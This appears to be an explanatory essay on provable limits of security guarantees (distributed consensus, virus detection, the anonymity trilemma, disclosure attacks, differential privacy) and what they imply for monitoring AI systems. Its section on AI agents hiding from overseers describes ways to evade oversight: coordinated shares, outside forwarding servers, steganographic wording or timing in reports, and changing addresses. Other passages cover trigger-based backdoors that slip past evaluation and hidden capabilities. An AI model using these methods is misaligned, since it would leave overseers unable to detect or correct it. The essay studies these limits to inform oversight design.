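# Security properties provably unattainable against strong adversaries, and what they imply for AI oversight

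## What it means to prove a security property unattainable

An impossibility result in computer security is a mathematical proof that no system can give a particular guarantee against a particular kind of opponent. Several fields have such proofs. In traffic analysis, the study of what an eavesdropper can learn from the timing and volume of encrypted messages, they limit how well a network can hide who is talking to whom. In distributed computing, they limit how reliably a group of machines can agree when some of them fail or send false messages. In differential privacy, where the publisher of a statistic adds random noise so that it reveals little about any one person, they limit how many questions a database can answer before the protection becomes weak. Many of these results leave the guarantee achievable, but only with a certain amount of extra delay, bandwidth or hardware, or a certain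 loss of accuracy.

The people responsible for an AI system, its overseers, rely on monitors, which are people, programs or other models that inspect what the system does and return a verdict. A capable system that worked against its overseers would be a strong adversary in the sense these fields study. Is it impossible to guarantee reliable monitoring of such a system? If so, is the only remaining option fail-closed shutdown, in which the system does nothing when there is doubt, an error or lost contact?

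*A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) counts more than 100 such proofs in that field, including lower bounds on the resources required, and stresses how much they depend on assumptions that practitioners take for granted. For example, Lynch and two colleagues proved that a sender and receiver on an unreliable channel cannot deliver messages reliably if they have only a limited number of packet labels. The proof assumed that, in the best case, each message takes a bounded number of packets. This looked like a technicality, but other researchers found a method that works without it. The method is useless in practice because it slows down with every message, but it shows that the impossibility result depends on that assumption.

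### What the opponent can see, do and compute

The most important assumption is the adversary model, which states what the adversary can see, do and compute. A passive adversary only watches, while an active one can also delay, alter or inject messages, or control some of the participants, as in the Byzantine generals problem, where traitors may tell different things to different parties. A partial observer sees some of the links in a network and a global observer sees all of them. The anonymity trilemma, a theorem about the delay and extra bandwidth needed to hide traffic, concerns a global observer. An adversary with bounded computing power cannot break good encryption in any useful time, but an unbounded one can try every key.

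If a weak opponent can defeat every possible design, so can any stronger one. In the best-known example, *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of machines will ever agree on a 0 or a 1. The proof assumes that no machine lies, every message eventually arrives intact, and at most one machine stops, so the opponent controls little more than timing. The result still holds if machines can also lie. But an impossibility proved for a strong opponent may not hold for a weaker one. A theorem about an observer who sees the whole network leaves open what someone tapping a single cable could learn, and a theorem about an all-powerful saboteur may not apply to an AI system with narrow permissions.

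### "For every protocol there is an attack"

Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no algorithm can detect all possible computer viruses without error. For any detector, one can write a program that runs the detector on itself, exits if the verdict is "infected", and spreads otherwise, so the detector is wrong about that program either way. This proof uses a different virus for each detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proves the stronger claim that there is a single virus that every detector misjudges. The virus has a slot that it fills with a random program each time it copies itself, so for any detector, some possible copy contains that detector and spreads only if the detector calls it clean.

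The order of the quantifiers can be read as an order of moves. In Cohen's version the virus writer moves second, already knowing the detector. In the later version the writer moves first and still wins. In both cases, though, winning only means that the detector makes at least one error. Chess and White say the practical impact is small, because no user would mind a false alarm on a contrived program that is on nobody's computer. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Fischer and colleagues likewise proved that every protocol has some run in which it never decides, not that every run fails. They pointed out that one might instead require termination with probability 1, and randomised protocols did achieve this.

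When a proof shows only that a failing case exists, its practical importance depends on who picks the case. On an ordinary network, nobody arranges the message delays to produce the one run that never ends. But an opponent who can study a detector and test inputs against it will search for one it gets wrong, so the existence of such an input matters. Randomness helps the defender here because the opponent, who may know the algorithm, has to act before the random choices are made.

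### Two worlds that look alike

According to Lynch, all of the proofs in the survey rest on one idea, the limits of local knowledge: if a machine receives the same information in two situations, it will behave the same way in both. To show that no defence can work, an indistinguishability argument takes an arbitrary defence and describes two situations that call for different responses but look identical to the defender. The defender must respond the same way in both, so it responds wrongly in one of them. Because the defence was arbitrary, the proof doesn't have to examine possible defences one by one, and it can cover designs that nobody has thought of yet.

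One of the oldest and simplest examples in Lynch's survey involves two programs that share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. They coordinate through a single shared variable, and each must eventually get its turn. Three possible values for the variable are enough, but Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard showed in 1976 that two are not. For any two-value scheme, they could find two situations in which the variable and the first program's internal state are the same, but the second program is using the printer in one and idle in the other. The first program cannot distinguish these situations, yet it must eventually go ahead if the second is idle and must wait if the second is printing.

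Views are rarely exactly equal outside such simple settings, so most security arguments have to cover views that are nearly the same. Let P₀ be the distribution of what a monitor sees when the system behaves harmlessly, and P₁ the distribution when it does not. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

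Any detector amounts to a set A of observations that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(A). Add the two:

false alarms + misses = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

The inequality holds because the bracket is a difference between the probabilities of one event under the two distributions, and the total variation distance (TV) is the largest such difference. A detector that chooses at random averages over such events, so it does no better. A detector reaches the bound by flagging exactly those observations that are likelier under P₁. Statisticians have long known this result, and the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test between two hypotheses. A monitor's advantage, meaning how much better than guessing it tells the two cases apart, can therefore never exceed the TV.

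Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor sees only how many outside connections an AI system makes during a task.

| Connections | Harmless system | Harmful system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two or more | 10% | 20% |

The distance is 0.1, so the false alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 90%. Flagging tasks with two or more connections gives 10% false alarms and 80% misses, while flagging tasks with any connection gives 30% and 60%. An overseer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms cannot reach the formula's minimum. The best policy is then to flag a random tenth of the tasks with two or more connections, which catches 2% of the harmful tasks and misses 98%. A more sophisticated monitor cannot improve on these results if it sees only the number of connections, but one that also sees where they go might.

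In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) applied the bound to language models used as monitors. The models read transcripts in which an assistant showed a user either that user's own record or another customer's, and Xu built the transcripts so that the distance was known exactly. At distance 0, all nine models scored at chance (50%), which is the best any monitor could do. At distance 1, every leak was a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak, while the models averaged 60.9%. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and explicitly telling them what to check closed most of the gap. A monitor's failure is therefore weak evidence that monitoring is impossible, because the monitor may not be using all the information it has.

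Xu also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. A leak between customers means that an answer would have changed if the other customer's data had been different. As a matter of logic, no single transcript can prove a leak, because a system that doesn't leak could have produced the same text. This leaves open whether the transcripts of two actual systems differ enough, on average, to be useful.

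### Safety and liveness

The two conflicting requirements in the printer example are of different kinds. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that are now standard. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two programs printing at once. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as each program getting its turn. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The system eventually halts" is a liveness property, but "the system halts within ten steps" is a safety property, because a system still running at step eleven has already violated it.

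Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and many impossibility results show that under certain conditions no system can satisfy both. Without the liveness requirement, the problem is often trivial. A program that never uses the printer never collides with another program over it, and a group of machines that never decides never disagrees. Fail-closed design relies on this, which also explains why shutdown looks so robust. A system that has really stopped breaks no further rules about what it must not do. But it also does no work, and for some systems, such as a hospital's, stopping can itself be what a safety property forbids.

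### Prices, and what the proofs rest on

Few of the results that bear on AI are as absolute as the one about agreement. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the two-worlds argument to quantify how much testing an evaluator needs. It compares a safe model with one that is identical except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a small fraction ε of the test distribution and a much larger share of what the model meets in use. The two models produce the same transcripts unless a test hits a trigger, and m random tests all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. If one test input in a thousand is a trigger, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting one and about 4,600 for 99%, which is feasible. If one in a billion is a trigger, the same chances require about 3 billion and 4.6 billion tests.

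This limit holds even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power, because the transcripts don't contain the information the evaluator needs. The theorem does not apply to an evaluator who can sample the inputs the model will receive in use, or who can inspect its internals with a reasonably accurate probe.

Srivastava also proves a different type of result, which rests on a hardness assumption from cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose a model misbehaves only when applying such a function to one half of its input gives the other half. Whoever holds the key can make every input in deployment a trigger, while an evaluator with realistic computing power and no key has a negligible chance of finding even one. But if the evaluator can compute the function in the forward direction, it can make a trigger by joining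 any value to its image. Srivastava points out that this removes the whole barrier, so the theorem depends on which functions the evaluator can call at least as much as on cryptography. Results of this type are also at risk because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a good enough algorithm could invalidate the assumption, whereas no algorithm can remove the detector bound.

### Who hides and who watches

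In traffic analysis and privacy, the defender hides and the adversary watches, so a theorem that hiding requires substantial resources is bad for the defender. In AI oversight, the defender watches and the system is the party with something to hide, so the same theorem may help the defender. In terms of the detector bound, the hider wants a small total variation distance and the watcher wants a large one. A proof that no hider can push this distance below some level without using bandwidth or time therefore gives the watcher a guarantee.

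But overseers benefit from such theorems only if their monitors see as much as the watcher in the theorem, who often sees every link and knows exactly how the hiding scheme works. This is close to what security engineers call complete mediation, meaning that every action with an outside effect passes through the checking mechanism. The agreement results need no such reversal of roles, because the defenders are already the honest participants and the opponent is among them.

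Hiding a capability also differs from hiding an activity. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the same principle as Lynch, that a verdict cannot differ between inputs the evaluator cannot tell apart. It concludes that a system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can act as though it did not and leave no trace, while one that draws coarser distinctions will be caught if the evaluator tests enough. The limit on hiding therefore applies to weaknesses, but an overseer usually wants to know whether a system is hiding a strength.

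## Hiding traffic from an observer who sees the whole network

Encryption hides what a message says, but not who sent it, where it went, when, or how long it was. An observer can sometimes infer what happened from those facts alone. For example, if an employee exchanges several long encrypted messages with a newspaper the night before a leak, an investigator has good reason to suspect the employee without reading the messages.

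Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, called this the traffic analysis problem. The paper assumes that anyone can learn the origin and destination of every message on the network, and can inject, remove or alter messages, but that no one can break the encryption. Chaum invented two of the main ways of hiding from such an observer, and they have different drawbacks.

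### Mixes and dining cryptographers

A mix is a relay that hides which incoming message corresponds to which outgoing one. The sender encrypts a message for its recipient, adds the recipient's address, and encrypts the result again for the mix. The mix removes the outer layer of encryption, collects a batch of items of equal length, sorts them and sends them on. An observer who sees every item enter and leave has no way to match them, because each item looks different when it comes out. The mix must also discard duplicates, because an attacker could otherwise resubmit a copy of an item and identify its output as the one that appears twice. Whoever runs a single mix can match every input to its output, so Chaum proposed a series of mixes, in which one honest mix is enough to keep the matches hidden.

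Mixes delay messages, since each mix has to wait for a batch. An observer can also still count how many messages each person sends and receives. To hide this, every participant would have to put the same number of items into each batch, adding dummies where needed, and then search the whole output for their own mail. Chaum admitted that this could be impractical and suggested sending a random number of dummies instead, but warned that this "may open the door to some kinds of statistical attack".

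The second design, from *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988), needs no relays. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner. They want to know whether it was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that a payer announces the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so the number of "different" announcements is even if nobody at the table paid and odd if one of them did.

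A cryptographer who did not pay cannot work out who did. Suppose this cryptographer sees two matching coins, and the other two announce "same" and "different". The one who said "different" paid if the hidden coin between those two matches the visible coins, and the one who said "same" paid if it does not. The hidden coin is fair, so both are equally likely, regardless of computing power. The group can send a message of any length by repeating the protocol for each bit, and the protocol works for any number of participants who share secret random bits in pairs.

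These networks, known as DC-nets, add very little delay but require a great deal of traffic, because everyone has to transmit whenever anyone does. Chaum estimated that on some channels the bandwidth would grow in proportion to the number of participants. If each of 10,000 participants shared a key with every other, they would need about 50 million keys. With fewer keys, fewer people need to collude to expose a sender. If participants share keys only with their neighbours in a ring, two people can collude to expose the person between them. Any participant can also block the channel by transmitting all the time.

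### The anonymity trilemma

Tor, a network with millions of users, is fast and adds little traffic, but its anonymity is weak against an observer who sees the whole network. Researchers had long suspected that this tradeoff was unavoidable. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) proved that no protocol can combine strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead.

Anonymity is defined here by a game. The adversary names two users and a message. One of the users sends the message to a recipient whom the adversary controls, and the adversary watches every link and guesses who sent it. The adversary's advantage, δ, is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty. Anonymity is strong if δ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of η, a security parameter on which the network's size and overheads depend.

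Time passes in rounds, and a packet can make one hop per round. Let ℓ be the number of rounds a message may take to arrive, and β the number of dummy messages per user per round. In the simplest case, users take turns, so that exactly one real message enters the network in each round. Strong anonymity is then impossible if

2ℓβ < 1 − ε(η)

where ε(η) is one over some fixed power of η. The condition assumes that ℓ is smaller than the number of users, N, and that the users together send at least one dummy per round. It applies even if every relay is honest.

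The proof covers every protocol that fits the model, in four steps.

1. **A simple adversary.** When the message arrives, the adversary looks for any chain of observed packets that could have carried it from Alice in at most ℓ rounds, and does the same for Bob. If only one of them has such a chain, the adversary names that person. If both do, the adversary flips a coin, even if one chain is a thousand times likelier than the other.
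2. **A necessary invariant.** Suppose Alice was the sender. The adversary is certain to win unless Bob also sent something in the ℓ rounds before the message arrived, and Alice's message passed through an honest relay after that. Any protocol that protects Alice must meet this condition.
3. **An ideal protocol.** Das and colleagues construct a protocol that meets the condition at least as often as any other. In the version they later published, it consults an oracle that knows all past and future messages and tries every possible arrangement of routes and delays. Nobody could build this, but if it fails, so does everything weaker.
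4. **The ideal protocol fails.** In ℓ rounds, users send ℓ real messages and βNℓ dummies. Even if the protocol spreads these over as many users as possible, the chance that Bob sent one of them is at most (ℓ + βNℓ)/(N − 1). The rest of the time, the adversary is certain to win.

This gives a bound for any number of users:

δ ≥ 1 − min(1, (ℓ + βNℓ)/(N − 1))

The shorter condition follows from this bound. If users together send at least one dummy message per round, then βNℓ is at least ℓ, so the fraction is at most about 2ℓβ. For a network of 10,001 users, the bound gives the following values:

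| Delay in rounds (ℓ) | Dummies per user per round (β) | Dummies per real message | Adversary's advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10 | at least 0.989 | at least 99.4% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 100 | at least 0.495 | at least 74.7% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | no bound | no bound |

In the middle row, 2ℓβ is exactly 1, so the shorter condition no longer rules out strong anonymity. But under the full bound, the adversary still names the right person three times out of four. The shorter condition is easier to remember but weaker by nearly a factor of two.

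In the last row, the packets sent during the delay outnumber the users, so Bob can always have sent one, and the bound falls to zero. A zero bound means only that this proof no longer guarantees the adversary anything. The simple adversary ignores all information about probabilities, and a cleverer one could do much better against the same network. A protocol with 100 rounds of delay and 100 dummies per message might still route the dummies so predictably that anyone could pick out the real message. The theorem gives the delay and dummy traffic that are necessary for anonymity, but they may not be sufficient.

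### Coordinating users and compromised relays

The 2017 proof does not cover DC-nets whose users have set up keys in advance. Its invariant requires Alice's message to pass through an honest relay, but a DC-net hides the sender without one. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) therefore extended the model to include user coordination. Several users each send a packet, called a share, and the recipient needs all the shares to reconstruct the message. Even the recipient cannot tell which share came from the real sender. If Bob contributed a share to Alice's message, an adversary who follows every packet from start to finish still cannot tell which of them sent it.

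This has limited benefit. If each real message comes with B dummies and all of them serve as shares, the chance that Bob sent one is B/(N − 1). With 10,001 users and 100 shares besides Alice's own, that chance is 1%. In the other 99% of cases the protocol needs honest relays and enough traffic, as before. Das and colleagues found that the basic requirement stays essentially the same. Unless everyone sends a share for every message, the delay has to be long enough for everyone to have sent something. They did not count the overhead of the coordination itself, so the real overhead is higher.

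Coordination matters more when the adversary controls some of the relays and can match what enters them with what leaves. Suppose 50 of 100 relays are compromised, and a message takes a random route through three of them. The chance that all three are compromised is 12%. With ten relays on the route, it falls to 0.06%. That would be excellent protection for many purposes, but it isn't strong anonymity, because the probability never becomes negligible when the route length is fixed. In general, no fixed delay is enough if the adversary controls at least as many relays as a message and its shares can visit. If all but a few relays are compromised, the delay must be at least on the order of the square root of the number of relays, or around 100 rounds for 10,000 relays.

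The one exception is a network where every user sends a share for every message, as in a DC-net. Strong anonymity is then possible with hardly any delay, even if every relay is compromised. With 10,001 users, each message requires 10,000 extra packets.

The model excludes protocols that exploit side channels, drop packets, allow unlimited delay, or shuffle packets inside a compromised relay so that the relay itself can't track them. It also assumes that each share belongs to a single message. The project's website, Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma*, presents this last assumption as a challenge, because a scheme that used the same shares for several messages, with low enough overhead and no trusted third party, would break the trilemma.

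### What repeated observation gives away

Strong anonymity is meant to hold under repeated observation, but Das and colleagues assume that users never go offline. Real users go on and offline, and an observer can exploit this even if the network is a perfect mix that leaks nothing about any single batch.

The simplest case is the intersection attack, which Danezis and Troncoso (2009) attribute to users repeatedly writing to the same friend. Suppose a mix handles 100 messages at a time and has 10,000 possible recipients. Each time Alice writes to her friend, the batch goes to the friend and up to 99 other people. A stranger has about a 1% chance of receiving something from any given batch. After two of these batches, only about one stranger will have been in both, and after three, usually only the friend is left.

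When Alice has several friends, the recipient sets no longer shrink to one person so easily. *Limits of Anonymity in Open Environments* (Kesdogan, Agrawal and Penz, 2002) solves this with the disclosure attack. The attacker first looks for one batch per friend, where each batch contains a message from Alice and no two batches share a recipient. Each batch's recipient set must then include exactly one friend, and intersecting these sets with those of further batches narrows each to a single name. The number of observations needed limits how long the mix can protect Alice. But finding batches with no shared recipients can take time exponential in the number of messages, so an attacker with enough data might still lack the computing power to use it.

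Danezis (2003), in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks*, removed that obstacle by taking averages. Let b be the batch size, and let u be the distribution from which the other senders choose their recipients. Averaged over many rounds, one part in b of the mail comes from Alice and the rest follows u. The attacker can therefore recover Alice's own distribution, v, by subtraction:

v = b × (average observed distribution) − (b − 1)u

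Suppose that Alice writes to m friends equally often and everyone else picks among N recipients at random. Danezis estimates that the attack works if m is below N/(b − 1) and the number of rounds, t, satisfies

t > [ml(√((m − 1)/m²) + √((N − 1)(b − 1)/N²))]²

where l is 2 for 95% confidence about each recipient and 3 for 99%. With 10,000 recipients, batches of 100 and ten friends, this comes to 64 rounds for 95% and 144 for 99%. By round 64, each friend will have received about seven messages on average and a stranger fewer than one. The attacker needs no more than addition and subtraction, and the first condition is the same one that Kesdogan and colleagues had found for their own attack, so any system vulnerable to the expensive attack is vulnerable to the cheap one.

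Privacy losses in databases add up similarly over many queries. For network traffic, the defence is for everyone to send the same amount all the time, which Chaum had described and then relaxed to save resources. If Alice sends in every round, an attacker has trouble learning what the traffic looks like without her.

An attacker who sees only part of the network can sometimes still greatly reduce the anonymity Tor provides. Murdoch and Danezis (2005), in *Low-Cost Traffic Analysis of Tor*, found that such an attacker could work out which relays were carrying a stream.

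### When an AI system is the one hiding

Suppose a company runs 10,001 AI agents on its own network, and a confidential file arrives at an address its security team controls. The team wants to know which agent sent it. This is close to the game in the trilemma, except that the overseer is now the adversary, and the agent has to accept delay or extra traffic to stay anonymous.

If the company operates every relay and can follow each packet through it, mixing is useless because no relay is honest from the agent's point of view. The agent can only coordinate with other agents. If there are at least as many relays as rounds of delay, the bound for agents that take turns becomes δ ≥ 1 − B/(N − 1). An agent that gets 100 others to send shares still leaves the overseer with an advantage of at least 0.99. To bring this advantage near zero, nearly all the other agents would have to take part in every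 message. The theorem doesn't count any communication needed to coordinate, so it also covers copies of one model that could agree on a scheme without communicating. The copies would still have to send the packets, which an overseer can count.

An overseer who watches only the links between relays learns much less if the network is busy. Das and colleagues also studied users who send at random, each with probability p per round. For honest relays, their bound is

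δ ≥ 1 − (½ + min(½, 1 − (1 − p)^ℓ))

If each agent sends something in 1% of rounds and messages may take ten rounds, the overseer's advantage is at least 0.40. If each agent sends in 10% of rounds, the bound falls to zero once messages may take seven rounds, even without dummy messages, because the other agents' ordinary messages provide enough cover. Agents that exchange messages all day may well send often enough for this to happen. A company that wants to rely on the theorem should therefore keep records inside its relays as well as watching the links between them.

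All of this depends on the overseer seeing every channel. If an agent can reach an outside server that forwards messages, the overseer sees only the first hop, and the theorem no longer applies. Partial observation might still catch the agent, as it often catches Tor users, but this isn't guaranteed. The overseer also has to recognise the forbidden message when it arrives. The adversary in the game controls the recipient and knows that either Alice or Bob sent the message, but if an agent writes to an accomplice, the overseer may not know there is anything to trace.

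Statistical disclosure does not require this knowledge, since it uses only records of who was active when. If an agent kept contacting the same accomplice through a mix, the attack would gradually identify the accomplice, taking 64 rounds under the conditions of the example above. But the attack works by averaging over rounds, so it would fail against a single transmission, and an agent that knew about it could change addresses.

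The trilemma does not help an overseer if agents hide meaning in permitted messages. An agent that sends another agent a daily report could pass on a secret through its choice of synonyms, or by sending the report a few seconds early or late. The theorem assumes that a hidden message travels in its own packets, which the observer can count, but this scheme adds no packets. It also assumes that nobody exploits side channels, and this scheme is one. Finally, the theorem measures how well the sender's identity is hidden, but everyone already knows who wrote the report. The agent can therefore pass on its secret with no dummy messages and almost no delay, and a complete record of the traffic would show only the expected report.

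To catch this, the overseer has to compare the wording and timing of the reports with those of an agent that has nothing to hide, and the detector bound applies to that comparison. The agent can keep the total variation distance small by hiding very little in each report, but this limits how much it can secretly communicate. The square-root law and work on confining programs both concern this limit.

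## How guarantees weaken with repeated use

Statistical disclosure works against a mix because every batch leaks a little about Alice's friends and the leaks add up. Published statistics have the same weakness. A hospital might safely announce how many of its patients have diabetes, but if it announces the number again after one patient leaves, the difference between the two counts reveals whether that patient has diabetes. Differential privacy measures this loss of privacy, and its theorems give the protection that remains after any number of releases.

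### A cap on what any observer can tell

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M for answering a question is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When δ is 0, researchers call the guarantee pure. Otherwise, publishers usually set δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n people. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) points out that a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record achieves δ = 1/n. For a count, random noise with an average size of about 10 is enough to give ε = 0.1.

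The definition is equivalent to a pair of limits on any observer who sees the answer and tries to tell whether the data were D or D′:

false alarms + e^ε × misses ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives

false alarms + misses ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.95, so the observer's advantage is at most 0.05. An observer who accepts a 1% false alarm rate will detect the person's presence at most 1.1% of the time. This is the same as the detector bound, except that the publisher now sets the maximum total variation distance. The limits hold regardless of the observer's computing power, but they weaken quickly as ε grows. The advantage can reach 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5.

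### How losses add up

The privacy loss of an answer y is ln(Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y]). A positive loss is evidence for D over D′. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones, so the losses add. If no single loss exceeds ε, the total after k answers is at most kε, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. This bound is called basic composition. If each answer has an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above 0, the overall guarantee is (kε, kδ). *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total loss to a budget of money, where spending more on an accurate answer to one question leaves less for the others.

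Basic composition allows for the worst case, in which every answer points the same way as strongly as it can. In practice some answers will point towards D′ even when the data are D. Under pure privacy, each loss lies between −ε and ε, and its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about ε² when ε is small. The total therefore drifts upwards by at most kε(e^ε − 1), and a standard inequality for sums of bounded steps limits how far chance can push it beyond that. Except with probability δ′, the total stays below

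ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved this result, known as advanced composition. If each answer also has its own δ, the overall allowance for exceptions is kδ + δ′, according to *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018). With ε = 0.1 per answer and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two theorems give these totals:

| Answers (k) | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
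|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

Advanced composition gives the better bound only from 29 answers onwards. By 10,000 answers, the drift accounts for 105 of the total of 153, so the total no longer grows as √k. Advanced composition helps more when the publisher plans ahead. To finish 10,000 answers with a total of about 1, the publisher can set ε = 0.002 for each answer under advanced composition but only 0.0001 under basic composition, which would require 20 times as much noise.

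Even an ε of 5.9 is a weak guarantee, since it allows an advantage of up to 0.99. Better accounting cannot remove the problem. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) notes that kε is the best possible bound for pure privacy. For the general case, *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact limit and constructs mechanisms that reach it.

Suppose a mechanism reports the same secret bit in every answer, and each answer is correct with probability e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or 52.5%, which satisfies pure privacy with ε = 0.1. An observer who takes the majority of 100 answers will be right about 69% of the time. With 1,000 answers the observer will be right 94% of the time, and with 10,000 will be wrong less than once in a million. The same accumulation can help an overseer who gathers evidence about a system over many tasks.

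### Too many accurate answers reveal the data

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that no way of altering the answers avoids this decline if the answers are both numerous and accurate. Their database contains one secret bit for each of n people. Each query returns the number of people in a named group whose bit is 1, with an error of at most E.

If the publisher answers this question for every possible group, an attacker can recover all but 4E of the bits. The attacker looks for any candidate database whose counts are all within E of the published answers. At least one exists, because the true database qualifies. One of the groups is the people who have a 1 in the true database but a 0 in the candidate. The true count for this group is its size, and the candidate's count is zero. Both are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to people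 with a 0 in the true database and a 1 in the candidate, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of the bits right, however the publisher generated the errors.

Asking about every group would take 2^10,000 questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack. As *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) restates the result, on the order of n log n random questions are enough to defeat privacy if the errors are much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. The publisher can prevent this attack by answering fewer questions or adding larger errors. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) also cautions that the theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed.

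Privacy can also fail without much warning. *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, by Dwork and Yekhanin, describes attacks of this kind as all-or-nothing. The attacker learns nothing until making about n queries, then learns most of the bits at once, so a publisher who waits for signs of a partial leak would act too late.

### Outside knowledge

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about anyone that could not be learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this standard. In the paper's example, Terry Gross's exact height is secret, but someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little by itself. When a database publishes the average,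 that person learns Gross's height.

The proof constructs such a hint for any useful release. A useful release must contain information its readers could not have predicted, and from this information one can extract a nearly random string r as long as the secret y. The hint is y combined with r bit by bit, plus the instructions for extracting r. For someone without the release, r works like a one-time pad, so the hint reveals almost nothing about y. Someone with the release can compute r and use it to recover y. For a secret of one bit, the hint might be that Gross is ill exactly when the published total is odd.

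The theorem assumes that the release contains enough unpredictable information to hide the secret and does not expose the secret by itself. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to noisy releases, and the attack needs little computing power. But they stress that the attack involves a single, "arguably contrived" adversary who happens to have exactly the right hint, and they do not conclude that publishers should give up.

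An attacker could learn Gross's height even if Gross were not in the database, so protecting the individual records could not have prevented it. Differential privacy therefore offers only a relative guarantee, that any outcome is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. An overseer who publishes test results faces the same limit. Any useful result could do harm when combined with something a capable system might already know, but the overseer can limit how much the result depends on any one test case.

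### Stopping when the budget is spent

The composition theorems above assume that the publisher fixes the privacy loss allowed for each answer in advance. Analysts often want to choose it as they go, allowing more for a question if the last answer was interesting. A privacy filter allows this by keeping a running total of the losses and refusing further questions once the next answer would push the total over a set limit. For pure differential privacy, the total is the sum of the ε values.

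This flexibility can itself weaken privacy, because the analyst's choices now depend on earlier random outcomes. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, call a filter free if the budget it enforces is itself a valid guarantee for the whole interaction. Earlier work had shown that simple filters for pure privacy are free, as are those for Gaussian privacy. Under Gaussian privacy with parameter μ, using an answer to tell the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. The squares of μ add across answers, so 100 answers with μ = 0.1 each give a total of μ = 1 and an advantage of at most 0.38.

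Such filters summarise the privacy loss from each answer in one number, which is often an overestimate. A more exact filter would track the whole distribution of the loss, but Regehr and colleagues proved that this does not, in general, keep an analyst who chooses questions adaptively within the budget. Suppose an analyst may ask either of two questions in the second round, and both would keep the total within budget. If each question is more revealing in different circumstances, the analyst can use the first answer to pick whichever will reveal more, and the interaction as a whole can exceed the budget even though neither fixed sequence of questions would. Apart from degenerate cases, the exact filter enforces every budget only if all permitted questions and their combinations can be ranked from least to most revealing. Such a ranking exists for Gaussian questions but not, in general, for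 pure ones. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also finds that the exact filter fails in general but is valid under certain structural conditions.

Regehr and colleagues showed that the failure is limited for questions where D is as hard to mistake for D′ as D′ is for D. The guarantee then worsens by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also designed a filter that more accurately subtracts each answer's privacy loss from a Gaussian budget. When each loss is small compared with the budget, the filter on average permits about 57% more pure questions than the older Gaussian filter, and as many as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

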